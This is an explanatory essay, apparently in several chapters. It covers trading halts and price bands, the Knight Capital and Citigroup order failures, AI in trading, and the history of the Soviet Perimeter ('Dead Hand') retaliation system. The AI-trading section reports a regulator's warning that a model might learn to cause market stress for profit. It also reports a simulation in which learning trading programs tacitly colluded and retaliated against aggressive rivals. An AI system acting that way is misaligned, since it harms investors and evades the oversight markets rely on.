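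Under the LULD Plan, as the official rules are called, each band surrounds a reference price, which is normally the average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day the band extends 5 per cent either way for large companies' shares and 10 per cent for most others. Suppose a large company's shares closed at $25 yesterday and have averaged $24 over the last five minutes. Yesterday's close only determines the percentage, because shares at $3 or less get wider bands. The band is then

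*$24 ± 5 per cent of $24 = $22.80 to $25.20*

No exchange may fill an order below $22.80. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to that price, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers accept all the offers at $22.80 or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the stock's main exchange pauses trading everywhere for five minutes. More than 90 per cent of countdowns end within five seconds, according to the SEC. A limit like this would have blocked every one-cent trade in Accenture in 2010.

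The bands limit how fast a share can fall more than how far. A share that lost 1 per cent a minute would stay within about 3.5 per cent of its reference price, so it could lose a quarter of its value in half an hour without triggering a trading pause.

A separate rule covers falls in the whole market. Since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 drops 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent it stops for the day. The first two halts apply until 3:25 p.m., so the rule would have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, when the index fell by about 8.6 per cent. It halted trading four times in March 2020, at the start of the pandemic. Unlike the five-second pause in Chicago, a 15-minute halt is long enough for people to talk to each other and change their minds.

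Regulators also banned stub quotes in December 2010. For large companies' shares, a market maker's offers must now stay within 8 per cent of the best price for most of the day.

The last main change was the SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010. It requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange and reject any that look like mistakes or would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. The broker's chief executive must certify the checks every year.

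There is reasonable evidence that the price bands helped. The exchanges, assessing their own system, found that stocks had fewer days with many cancelled trades. SEC economists found less extreme short-lived volatility, but the result depended on their method. But another study by SEC staff found that pauses and cancelled trades in smaller stocks were more common than under the earlier system. The SEC thinks inaccurate reference prices at the start of the day may explain this, and the exchanges have since changed how they calculate those prices.

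### Two firms that lost control of their orders

The market access rule was already in force when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the loss happened.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. New code added in July 2012 reused a software switch that had once turned on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A technician copying the new code to the eight servers missed one, and nobody checked.

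On the morning of 1 August, the switch turned on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. But Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program in 2005 without retesting Power Peg, so it no longer stopped. It turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

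Knight's staff could have disconnected the program at any time. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent them 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but Knight had not designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Engineers looked for the fault while the program kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which turned on Power Peg there as well and made the problem worse.

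An automatic limit on Knight's total holdings would have stopped the losses without anyone having to understand the fault. The rule required such a limit, but Knight didn't have one. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, and the firm merged with a competitor in 2013.

The mistake at Citigroup ten years later began with a person. On 2 May 2022 a trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for their value. Each unit was worth over $7,600, so this created an order for $444 billion.

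Traders could override the "soft" blocks in Citigroup's software but not the "hard" ones. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the order set off 711 alerts in a single pop-up window that showed only the first 18. The trader dismissed the window without scrolling down. The software had waited for a human to approve the order, but the window made it very easy to do so without reading the alerts.

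The hard blocks stopped $255 billion of the order, according to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator. The rest went to a selling algorithm because the London desk, unlike Citigroup's New York desk, had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The teams responsible for monitoring trading did not alert the trader. One received only 8 of 234 suspension alerts because its system had filtered out the others. Another, covering for colleagues on leave, did not respond to 284 warnings about very large orders.

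The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order after about 15 minutes. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and Sweden's main index had briefly fallen by about 8 per cent. Citigroup lost around $50 million on the trades, according to press reports, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The damage could have been much worse, but the algorithm, unlike Waddell & Reed's program in 2010, was set to spread its sales over the rest of the day. It had sold less than 1 per cent of the shares it had been given to sell.

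### A crash with no culprit

On 15 October 2014 the price of American government bonds shot up and fell back within 12 minutes. Bond futures exchanges had circuit breakers, but the platforms for trading the bonds themselves did not.

Disappointing retail sales figures came out at 8:30 a.m., and by 9:30 there were far fewer offers to buy and sell than usual. Between 9:33 and 9:39, the yield on the ten-year bond fell by 0.16 percentage points with no apparent news, and by 9:45 it had almost recovered, according to *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, by Carpenter, Chaboud and colleagues. Yields fall when prices rise, and in those first six minutes the bond's price rose by about 1.4 per cent. Somebody who bought at the top lost almost that much in the next six minutes, but the seller gained the same amount, so adding up a total loss makes little sense.

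A joint report by the U.S. Treasury and four other American agencies (2015) found no single cause and no unusually large order. Automated trading firms did more than half of the trading. They kept the gap between their buying and selling prices small throughout, but offered to trade smaller amounts. The banks that also make markets in these bonds quoted worse prices, and for a time offered almost nothing for sale.

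In the bond market, a pause might have interrupted the price swing, but investigators did not find an order that a better check should have blocked. Knight and Citigroup, by contrast, each had an identifiable fault that somebody could have fixed in advance. The bond market case therefore makes it harder to argue that the right rule would have prevented the Flash Crash.

### When the safeguards got in the way

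On the morning of 24 August 2015, some of the limits introduced after the Flash Crash made trading worse. Share prices were falling around the world. Before the American market opened at 9:30, the E-mini had dropped 5 per cent, the most its exchange allowed, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds were delayed, and attributes the delays to safeguards against a crash. The funds were open, but traders could not easily tell what they were worth. Fund prices plunged, and the price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products.

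Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, trace the price swings to a surge in trading and a drop in the number of offers. A large fund that held only Nasdaq shares also fell much further than those shares did, even though they had opened on time, so late openings cannot be the whole explanation.

After a pause, NYSE Arca, an exchange where many of these funds trade, would reopen a fund only within a narrow range of prices. This became a problem when prices started to recover. If a fund worth $100 had crashed to $70 and could reopen only slightly above $70, buyers would quickly push the price to the top of its band and cause another pause. According to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*, an SEC staff study concluded that the narrow range slowed the recovery and may have caused additional pauses.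 Investors whose market orders sold funds far below their value lost money to the buyers.

In 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that the range of allowed prices widens each time they have to extend a reopening auction. Trading can't resume elsewhere until the main exchange has held that auction.

China had a worse experience with market-wide halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main share index fell 5 per cent, and for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. The two levels were so close that after the first halt, investors had a strong reason to sell before the second. On 7 January the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

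### Automatic selling in crypto markets

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no shared system of halts, and many let customers trade with large amounts of borrowed money. A trader who puts down $1,000 to hold $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls by 10 per cent. To avoid being left with the loss, the exchange runs a program that sells the position shortly before that point. As with stop-loss orders, each forced sale can trigger the next.

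On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin fell by more than 10 per cent, and many smaller coins fell much further. Within 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Much of the selling took place in roughly an hour. The $19 billion is the size of the positions, so the traders' own losses were smaller. The total may be higher, because exchanges may not have reported every forced closure.

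Several exchanges also closed profitable positions, because the losing traders' deposits could not cover what they owed. This surprised traders who had thought they were protected. The exchange Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation, mainly because some coins that customers had pledged as security had collapsed in price on its platform.

The programs worked as the exchanges had designed them to, and most of the exchanges stayed solvent. The exchanges needed them because there is no practical way to collect debts from anonymous customers at night or at weekends. But no customer could stop a forced sale once it had started, and no authority could pause the whole market.

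### Why trading stayed fast

None of the new American limits slowed ordinary trading, and trading firms have kept spending heavily on speed. If the E-mini jumps in Chicago, a firm in New York might, for a moment, still be offering to sell SPY at the old price. Its program sends a cancellation while other firms' programs send orders to accept the offer. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive takes effect, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

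Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) measured these races on the London Stock Exchange using records that included failed attempts to trade or cancel, and so identified losers as well as winners. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, had a race about once a minute, most commonly lasting five to ten millionths of a second. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms had more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. A typical race was worth very little, but the economists estimated that races were worth around $5 billion a year in total across share markets worldwide. If a firm slowed down on its own, its competitors would trade against its outdated offers before it could cancel them.

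Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed ending the race for speed with *frequent batch auctions*. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. Being ten millionths of a second faster would help a firm only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of that interval. The rest of the time, firms would have to compete on price.

The main difficulty is getting exchanges to switch to batch auctions. An exchange that switched alone could lose orders to competitors that fill them immediately, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections. Taiwan had used batch auctions for years but moved to continuous trading in March 2020. One American exchange, IEX, delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. With either a delay like that or an auction every tenth of a second, programs rather than people would still decide individual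 trades.

Automation also made trading cheaper, which gave regulators a good reason not to reverse it. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York exchange's gradual introduction of automated quotes in 2003 and found that more automated trading narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices, especially for large companies. Part of the longer-term saving has another cause. In 2001 regulators made exchanges quote prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar, which allowed the gap to shrink from about six cents to one. Even so, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that speed races cost only about 50 cents on a $10,000 trade.

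Average trading costs can fall while rare crashes get worse, so they can't show on their own whether markets took back control. The U.S. Treasury and other agencies raised this possibility after the bond market's 12-minute swing. If so, investors would be saving a little on every trade in exchange for an occasional large loss, and with so few crashes to measure, it is hard to tell whether that is a good deal.

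### What is known about AI in trading

When traders say "AI," they mostly mean machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. There is good evidence that financial firms use machine learning, but much less that it makes trading decisions by itself.

In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 75 per cent of financial firms said they were using some form of AI. Only 2 per cent of the uses they reported involved fully autonomous decisions. The survey included insurers and retail banks, so it isn't a direct measure of trading. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in October 2024 that AI's share of patent applications for algorithmic trading had risen from 19 per cent in 2017 to over half in every year since 2020, though patents show only what firms might do. The IMF also found that funds using AI to pick shares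 replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. This finding reflects real trades, but only by a small group of funds.

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar AI models could build up the same positions and then sell together in a crisis. It also suggested that a model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has said that authorities lack good data on how firms use AI, and in October 2025 it published a report on improving their monitoring. In January 2026 a British parliamentary committee criticised the country's regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked for AI-specific stress tests.

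Some experimental evidence suggests that learning programs can come to behave alike without being told to. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) built a simulated market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs could not communicate, but they learned to compete less with each other, which made all of them more profitable. In some versions of the market, they learned to retaliate when prices suggested that another program was trading aggressively. In others, each program had a few bad results from aggressive trading early on and never tried it again. Real markets have many more competitors and change constantly, so the experiment shows only that such behaviour is possible.

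The best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) inferred which stations had adopted pricing software from how often their prices changed. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both seemed to have adopted it.

AI may be less prone than people to copying the crowd. Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the Federal Reserve System, put language models through a laboratory experiment in which human traders often ignore their own information and follow earlier traders. The models relied more on their own information than people had. However, if many firms use the same model and give it the same news, their programs could all sell at once without copying one another.

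The limits introduced since 2010 would apply to that kind of selling, since a price band works the same way whatever program sends the order. They would not affect programs that learn not to compete, because investors would get slightly worse prices every day without any price moving far enough to cause a pause.

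## How did the Soviet Dead Hand work, and was it fully automatic?

Nobody can study Perimeter, the Soviet system for nuclear retaliation, the way regulators study the automatic trading limits on American exchanges. Those limits pause trading in individual shares so often that regulators can see how they work in practice and correct them. The attack that would have set off Perimeter never came, and Russia keeps the documents secret.

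Most of what outsiders know comes from Soviet officers and engineers who talked after the Cold War. John Hines, a former US Army officer, interviewed many of them in Moscow for a Pentagon-funded study. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) reproduces the interview records. Hines's doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), draws on the same interviews and weighs the witnesses' accounts against each other.

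The witnesses agree about most of the parts, but disagree about whether sensors alone could take the last step before launch or a crew in a bunker had to take it. Many writers call the whole Perimeter system the Dead Hand, but some of the witnesses used that name only for an automatic trigger that needed no crew. Someone using the name that way could truthfully say that the Dead Hand never entered service, even though Perimeter did.

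### From a crisis to a launch

In the early years of the Soviet arsenal, nuclear orders went out by cable or radio. *False alarms and incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that each order included codes, which units compared with codes that the General Staff (the top military headquarters) had distributed in advance. The system worked only if someone was alive to send the order and the communication lines were intact. By the late 1970s, Soviet leaders had begun to fear "decapitation", an American strike that would kill them before they could respond, according to a Daily Kos (2009) interview about David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*.

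Two accounts give the fullest outline of how Perimeter would have worked. One is Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. Bruce Blair was an American nuclear analyst who had once been a missile launch officer himself. The other is a 2009 article by Nicholas Thompson in the magazine *Wired*, which relies heavily on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on the system. Together they describe six steps:

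1. **Activation.** In a crisis, the General Staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker. The message contains part of the "unlock" codes that normally prevent lower-ranking units from launching missiles. Without it, the station cannot order a launch.
2. **Detecting explosions.** Sensors look for the effects of nuclear explosions, which include a flash of light, a shock through the ground, radiation and a jump in air pressure.
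3. **Checking for silence.** Other equipment monitors the links to the General Staff. In Thompson's account, if the links still work and there are no further signs of attack for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shuts down, because somebody is presumably still alive to give orders.
4. **The crew.** If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in the bunker, whatever their rank.
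5. **The command missiles.** A buried low-frequency antenna sends the launch order to sites up to 600 miles away. There, rockets that carry radio transmitters record the order and take off.
6. **The broadcast.** The rockets fly over the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, transmitting launch orders. The nuclear missiles below receive the orders directly and fire without any action by their own crews.

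Sending the order through space made it more likely to reach the missiles, because bombs could cut a cable or destroy a radio mast much more easily than they could stop a rocket already in flight. Hines reports that a former head of the rocket forces' science committee complained of having only one military communications cable between Moscow and the Far East.

The rockets had to survive the attack first. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the rocket forces' control systems, said that these rockets' silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, over 230 times normal air pressure. He put the figure for ordinary Soviet missile silos at just over 100 kilograms.

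Vitalii Katayev, a former Communist Party adviser on strategic weapons, said the plan also assumed that Soviet missiles would switch from targeting enemy missiles to targeting sites of economic value. By the time Perimeter acted, many of the American silos would have been empty.

It isn't clear whether the system needed all the sensors' signals or only one. Korobushin spoke of a combination of light, radioactivity and pressure, but the record of Katayev's interview lists the signals with "or" between them. Both records come from an interviewer's notes, which are weak evidence for such a small difference in wording. If the system needed all the signals, an earthquake could not have set it off, since earthquakes don't produce a flash or radiation. If any one was enough, the risk of a false reading was much higher, and the check for lost communications mattered more.

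### The test of 13 November 1984

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. They looked like part of an ordinary test. Blair later pieced together what had happened from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details.

The General Staff started the exercise from a mock war room in Leningrad. It sent the activation message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. Blair thought that if there had been a real crisis in 1993, the message would probably have gone from an underground war room in Moscow to a radio bunker at Chekhov, 40 miles to the south.

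The station then sent a launch order to the Kapustin Yar test site, in southern Russia. A command missile there, a converted SS-20, took off automatically and flew to within radio range of the SS-18s in Kazakhstan. One SS-18, the largest type of Soviet nuclear missile, had been prepared for the exercise. When it received the order from space, it left its silo and flew to a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula, on the Pacific coast.

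Blair doesn't explain the 40 minutes between the launches. Since he says that a command missile stays in flight for about 30 minutes, the SS-18 probably launched some time after it received the order. The engineers may have added a delay so that the Americans would not connect the two launches.

The test is good evidence that the second half of the system worked. A radio station could launch a rocket hundreds of miles away, and that rocket could launch a nuclear missile with no help from the missile's crew. The test is much weaker evidence about the first half. The exercise didn't include a nuclear explosion near Moscow, so the sensors had nothing to detect unless the engineers fed them false readings. Blair also doesn't describe what the people at the radio station did that day, and an outside observer couldn't have told whether an officer or a circuit sent the order to Kapustin Yar.

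### When did it enter service?

According to most histories of Perimeter, the Soviet government ordered work on the system in 1974, engineers first flew a command missile in 1979, and the system went on duty in January 1985. If those dates are right, the November 1984 test was one of the last checks before it entered service.

Hines gives an earlier date for the command missiles, concluding that they were very probably in place by the mid-to-late 1970s. Katayev had told him that design work began in the mid-1960s and that such weapons took 10 to 15 years to develop. The interview record supports this conclusion less well than the thesis suggests. When Hines asked whether "the missiles" were operational by 1981, Katayev answered that they definitely were by the early 1980s. Some command missiles may have been usable before the whole system formally went on duty. But the question was about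 the missiles, so Katayev's answer doesn't date the automatic trigger or even show that one existed.

### Four witnesses

Hines asked four men about the trigger within nine months. All of them had held senior posts, and they split two against two.

| Witness | Former post | Date of interview | The automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen. Varfolomei Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces | 10 December 1992 | In place, but off outside a crisis |
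| Gen. Andrian Danilevich | Assistant for doctrine to chiefs of the General Staff | 14 December 1992 | Too dangerous, and rejected |
| Vitalii Katayev | Party adviser on strategic weapons | 23 June 1993 | One of two ways to launch the command missiles |
| Viktor Surikov | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | 11 September 1993 | Designed and approved, then rejected by Marshal Akhromeyev |

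Korobushin raised the subject himself when Hines asked about an American directive that discussed attacking the Soviet leadership early in a war. He replied that such an attack would have been futile. According to Hines and colleagues, he said that a system called the Dead Hand would launch every remaining missile even if all the leaders and command centres were gone, so "there was no need for anyone to push a button". Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it. "The system is not on," Korobushin said. "It is to be activated only during a crisis."

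This is the best-known statement in favour of a fully automatic Dead Hand, but it is ambiguous. Korobushin may have meant that nobody needed to push the button in the Kremlin, or the ones in the missile fields, and Perimeter made both unnecessary even with a crew in the bunker. He also had good reason to make the system sound formidable, because he was telling an American that an American plan would have failed. Hines recalls that he spoke angrily.

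Katayev gives the clearest testimony for a launch with no crew. Hines records him describing two ways to fire a command missile. In one, the leadership gives the order directly because there isn't enough time for normal procedures. In the other, a decision-maker in Moscow lifts a block that prevents firing, and control passes to automatic triggers beside each missile. The missile then launches when sensors there detect an attack. Katayev said the basic expectation was that all the decision-makers would be dead by then.

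But Katayev may not have known exactly what the military had installed. His department dealt with developing and producing weapons, and he told Hines on another occasion that it had no control over what the army did with them. His testimony was also not independent of Korobushin's, because he had taken part in Korobushin's interview, which was held in Katayev's office. Hines and colleagues write that they tried to question witnesses separately to keep them from influencing one another, but that people who helped arrange an interview sometimes had to be present.

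Danilevich's interview, four days after Korobushin's, is the only one of these four for which there is a tape, and it is the hardest to interpret. He first said that the Soviet Union had built a system in which, after "a massive hit", a missile "gave a signal for the automatic use of the remaining nuclear weapons". A few minutes later he called such automation dangerous because it could start a nuclear war by accident, and said that "this idea was rejected and it was not developed in practice". In the transcript by Hines and colleagues, he then listed "the system of automatic missiles" among the ways to send a launch order.

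These statements are consistent if Danilevich meant different things by "automatic". The Soviet Union built command missiles that passed on the launch order automatically, but it rejected the idea of letting a machine decide to launch those missiles. One exchange supports this reading. Hines pointed out that in the similar American system, which also used rockets to broadcast launch orders, somebody had to push a button to launch the rocket. Danilevich answered, "Yes, that's right," and added that the signal was then transmitted automatically. But he may have been agreeing only about the American system, and part of his answer on the tape is unclear.

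Surikov gave the most specific account of a rejection. He said that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with sensors for ground shock, light and radiation. He presented it to his director and to Oleg Baklanov, the party secretary in charge of military industry, and both approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the trigger existed. Surikov said in the record that Hines and colleagues published that, as a result, the trigger "was never realized".

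Surikov's account deserves considerable weight because engineers rarely invent stories in which the customer rejects their work. But he could speak with authority only about his own design, and another group might have built a different trigger without telling him. The date is also uncertain. Hines places the rejection after September 1984, when Akhromeyev became Chief of the General Staff. But Baklanov became a party secretary only in 1988, and Akhromeyev left his post at the end of that year. If Surikov had the titles right, he was proposing to add an automatic trigger to a system that had been in service for about three years. He may just as easily have given Baklanov's later title by mistake, in which case the proposal could have come before the system went on duty.

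Hines also asked another general, Yurii Kirshin, whether Korobushin or Danilevich was more authoritative on nuclear doctrine. Kirshin chose Danilevich, because the rocket forces did not see the most sensitive plans. His answer is useful for judging whether the General Staff would accept an automatic launch, but less so for judging whether a particular bunker contained a particular trigger. That was a technical matter, and Kirshin described Korobushin as technically very knowledgeable.

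Hines concluded that the command missiles were very probably real, and that the research institute had designed the automatic trigger and possibly built a prototype. He thought it was "not clear" that the Soviet Union had ever fully deployed the trigger.

### A small team in the bunker

Blair's article appeared in the *New York Times* on 8 October 1993, less than a month after Surikov's interview. In it, Blair called the system a "doomsday machine", but wrote that a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. He later used the term "semi-automatic". Many later writers took "doomsday machine" to mean that no people were involved.

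"Mechanical procedures" could describe two different jobs. The officers might have had the authority to decide whether to launch, or they might have had standing orders to turn their keys once the indicators showed an attack and the lines to Moscow were dead. Under standing orders, they would still have had to carry out the launch, but it would not have depended on their judgement.

Yarynich described the first kind. In Thompson's article, the system gives authority to whoever is on duty in the bunker, who might be a senior official sent there during the crisis or a junior officer in his twenties, and that person chooses whether to press the button. Hoffman's book, also from 2009, likewise says that Soviet officials considered a fully automatic Dead Hand but rejected it and built a system in which duty officers in a deep underground sphere made the final decision. Pavel Podvig, who has studied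 Russian nuclear forces for decades, has also described Perimeter as a system with people in it.

These later accounts are more detailed than the 1992 and 1993 interviews, but they aren't independent of each other. Thompson and Hoffman both relied on Yarynich, and Blair worked with him for years. Yarynich also believed that Perimeter had made the world safer, and the crew was part of his argument. But he had direct experience of the system, which neither Danilevich nor Katayev claimed to have.

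Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, leave open whether the system went into service with an automatic trigger, but direct readers to a 2002 book by Steven Zaloga and a 2003 article by Blair for the view that it did. They also write that "several" of the people Hines interviewed said the trigger was deployed. The published records include only two who said so, Korobushin and Katayev, and one of them had listened to the other.

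### Which account fits best?

The evidence favours a system with a crew. The engineer who designed the crewless trigger and a general who advised the Chief of the General Staff both said that the military had rejected it. Yarynich, who had no obvious connection to either man, described a bunker with people in it, as did Blair's sources, who included operators of the system.

Korobushin's evidence also makes sense if the system had a crew and he meant that nobody in the Kremlin or the missile fields had to push a button. A crew would also explain why he boasted about the Dead Hand after advising Akhromeyev against an automatic trigger. He might have opposed a different design from the one that went into service.

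Katayev's account is much harder to reconcile with the others. He described local triggers beside each command missile, whereas Blair and Yarynich described a central bunker that sent out an order by radio, so the accounts differ in the basic layout as well as in the number of people. Katayev may have remembered a proposal he had seen, perhaps Surikov's, since the two men listed almost the same sensors. Or both versions may have existed, and Yarynich either didn't know about the one Katayev described or didn't want to discuss it.

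It is therefore likely, but far from certain, that a person had to take the final step before any Soviet machine could start a nuclear war. The evidence is perhaps half a dozen recollections of one of the world's most secret systems, most of them in translated notes. A technical manual or a set of orders for the duty crew could overturn this conclusion. There is better evidence for an earlier safeguard. Korobushin, Katayev, Blair and Yarynich disagree about the trigger, but they all said that somebody had to switch the system on first.

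### What did the Soviet Union hand over?

In peacetime, the system could not launch anything. People had to activate it, and on the likelier account a second group of people had to act before the command missiles took off. When engineers offered to remove the second group, the military apparently refused. The common claim that the Soviets handed the launch decision to a machine is therefore overstated, even if Katayev was right.

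The Soviets still handed a great deal over to the machine. Under normal procedures, someone in authority had to conclude that the country was under nuclear attack, but when Perimeter was active, the system determined this from sensor readings. It also determined whether the leadership was still functioning by checking whether communication lines were open, although the loss of those lines was only indirect evidence that the leaders were dead.

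The crew was the human in the loop for launching the command missiles, but there was no human in the loop for anything that followed. Ordinarily, officers in the missile fields would have received an order, checked its codes and launched. Perimeter bypassed these officers, which removed many people who might have questioned the order or refused to carry it out. Ballistic missiles can't be recalled, and by then there might have been nobody left to give such an order.

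Like the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003, the Dead Hand crew would also have relied on their system for information. They were underground and could not look outside, so before deciding whether to act, they would have learned only through the system that the sensors had registered explosions and that Moscow wasn't answering. Their situation was better in one respect, because few harmless events seem likely to produce a flash, a shock, radiation and a dead line to the General Staff together. But if the readings had been wrong, the officers would have had few ways to find out.

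Under Dead Hand, Soviet leaders would have handed much of their authority to a few duty officers, who could then fight a nuclear war on their behalf. This is called predelegation. The sensors and communication checks controlled when the officers received that authority. A fully automatic system would have delegated the final decision to the machine as well.

Activating the system was probably easier for a leader than ordering a launch. Hines and colleagues record Danilevich's memory of a 1972 exercise in which Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had to press a button to launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand shook, and he asked the defence minister several times whether it was really only an exercise. Another general, Igor Illarionov, told Hines that neither Brezhnev nor his predecessor, Nikita Khrushchev, had wanted to take personal responsibility for a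 launch. Switching on Perimeter would have killed nobody by itself. Somebody could switch it off if no attack came, and the leaders would not have to decide anything if one did.

Political leaders might not have made even that decision. Katayev spoke only of "the decision maker at the center", and the General Staff sent the message in the 1984 test. Blair wrote that the Russian military, like the American one, physically held all the codes it needed for a full nuclear attack. If so, only law and discipline enforced the rule that the president must approve an attack.

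### Is Perimeter still in use?

Russia kept the system after the Soviet Union collapsed. Korobushin described it in the present tense in December 1992, and Blair wrote in October 1993 that the Russians kept it ready for combat at all times and were spending heavily to modernise it. Korobushin's statement that it was off is consistent with Blair's account, because a crew can be on duty while the system waits for its activation message.

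In December 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. He described it as a way to get launch orders to missiles that could not receive them by other means. This is the most authoritative public statement on Perimeter's status, because he commanded the force that would use it. However, a commander also has an interest in making other countries believe that retaliation is certain.

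Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of the same force, told the Russian military weekly *Zvezda* in November 2018 that the system was working and that Russia had improved it. But the United States had just announced that it would leave the treaty banning ground-based medium-range missiles. Yesin worried that if the Americans put such missiles in Europe, they could destroy most of Russia's arsenal in a first strike, leaving Perimeter few missiles to launch. His account is somewhat more believable because he was complaining about a weakness rather than boasting.

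The equipment must have changed a lot since 1993, when Blair listed two kinds of command missile, one in SS-17 silos and the other on mobile SS-25 launchers. Russia retired the SS-17 in the 1990s, so any command missiles in use today are probably mobile or in newer silos.

In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand during an online argument with President Trump, who responded by announcing he was moving two nuclear submarines. Medvedev's post called the Dead Hand nonexistent, apparently as a joke, and gave no technical information. Neither Karakayev nor Yesin said whether a crew still has to take the last step.

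## Did the Dead Hand make accidental nuclear war more or less likely?

People who worked on Perimeter argued that it made accidental war less likely, because it gave Soviet leaders a reason not to fire on a false alarm. But a system that can launch missiles after the leaders are dead could also launch them by mistake. Whether Perimeter raised or lowered the overall risk depends on which effect was larger.

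### The minutes available

Soviet leaders feared an American strike that would kill them before they could order a response. One answer is *launch on warning*, which means firing when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This gets the missiles out of their silos in time, but nobody can call them back if the report is wrong.

General Korobushin gave Hines and colleagues the Soviet timings. Satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact. The military didn't consider the attack confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before the first impact. Sending the order from Moscow to every launch site took 13 seconds, and the missiles needed about 60 seconds to get ready. The time left for a decision was therefore

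*14 min − 13 s − 60 s = 12 min 47 s*

Korobushin thought this was more than enough, even if the leaders took over ten minutes to decide. But that would leave less than three minutes for everything else, such as finding the leaders and explaining what the radar had detected. The Pershing II missiles that the United States began to deploy in West Germany in late 1983 had a much shorter flight time. Katayev, the former party adviser, said the missiles' only possible targets were the leaders in Moscow, because the missiles could not reach most Soviet missile sites.

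Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, disputes the claim that the Soviet Union planned to launch on warning, arguing that it considered the idea in the late 1960s and rejected it. Instead, it planned to absorb the attack and retaliate with whatever survived. When an alarm came, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which allowed launch orders to reach the missiles but did not fire them. The General Staff would then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but only after the first explosions.

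The plan was less reckless than it sounds, because the Soviet military could retaliate even if few of its missiles survived an attack. One document that Podvig cites assumes that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would be left, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Korobushin and Podvig may both be right. Korobushin, who was responsible for the control systems, described what they could do, while Podvig describes what the leaders intended to do with them. Podvig agrees that a true launch on warning was technically possible. The disagreement matters here because Perimeter could have dissuaded leaders from launching on warning only if they might otherwise have done it.

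### The argument for waiting

Suppose a general tells the Soviet leader that American missiles may be 12 minutes away. If the leader waits and the attack is real, he may die before giving an order, and the United States may escape retaliation. If he fires and the alarm is false, he has started a nuclear war. With Perimeter, he can instead switch the system on, wait to see whether anything explodes, and switch it off if nothing does.

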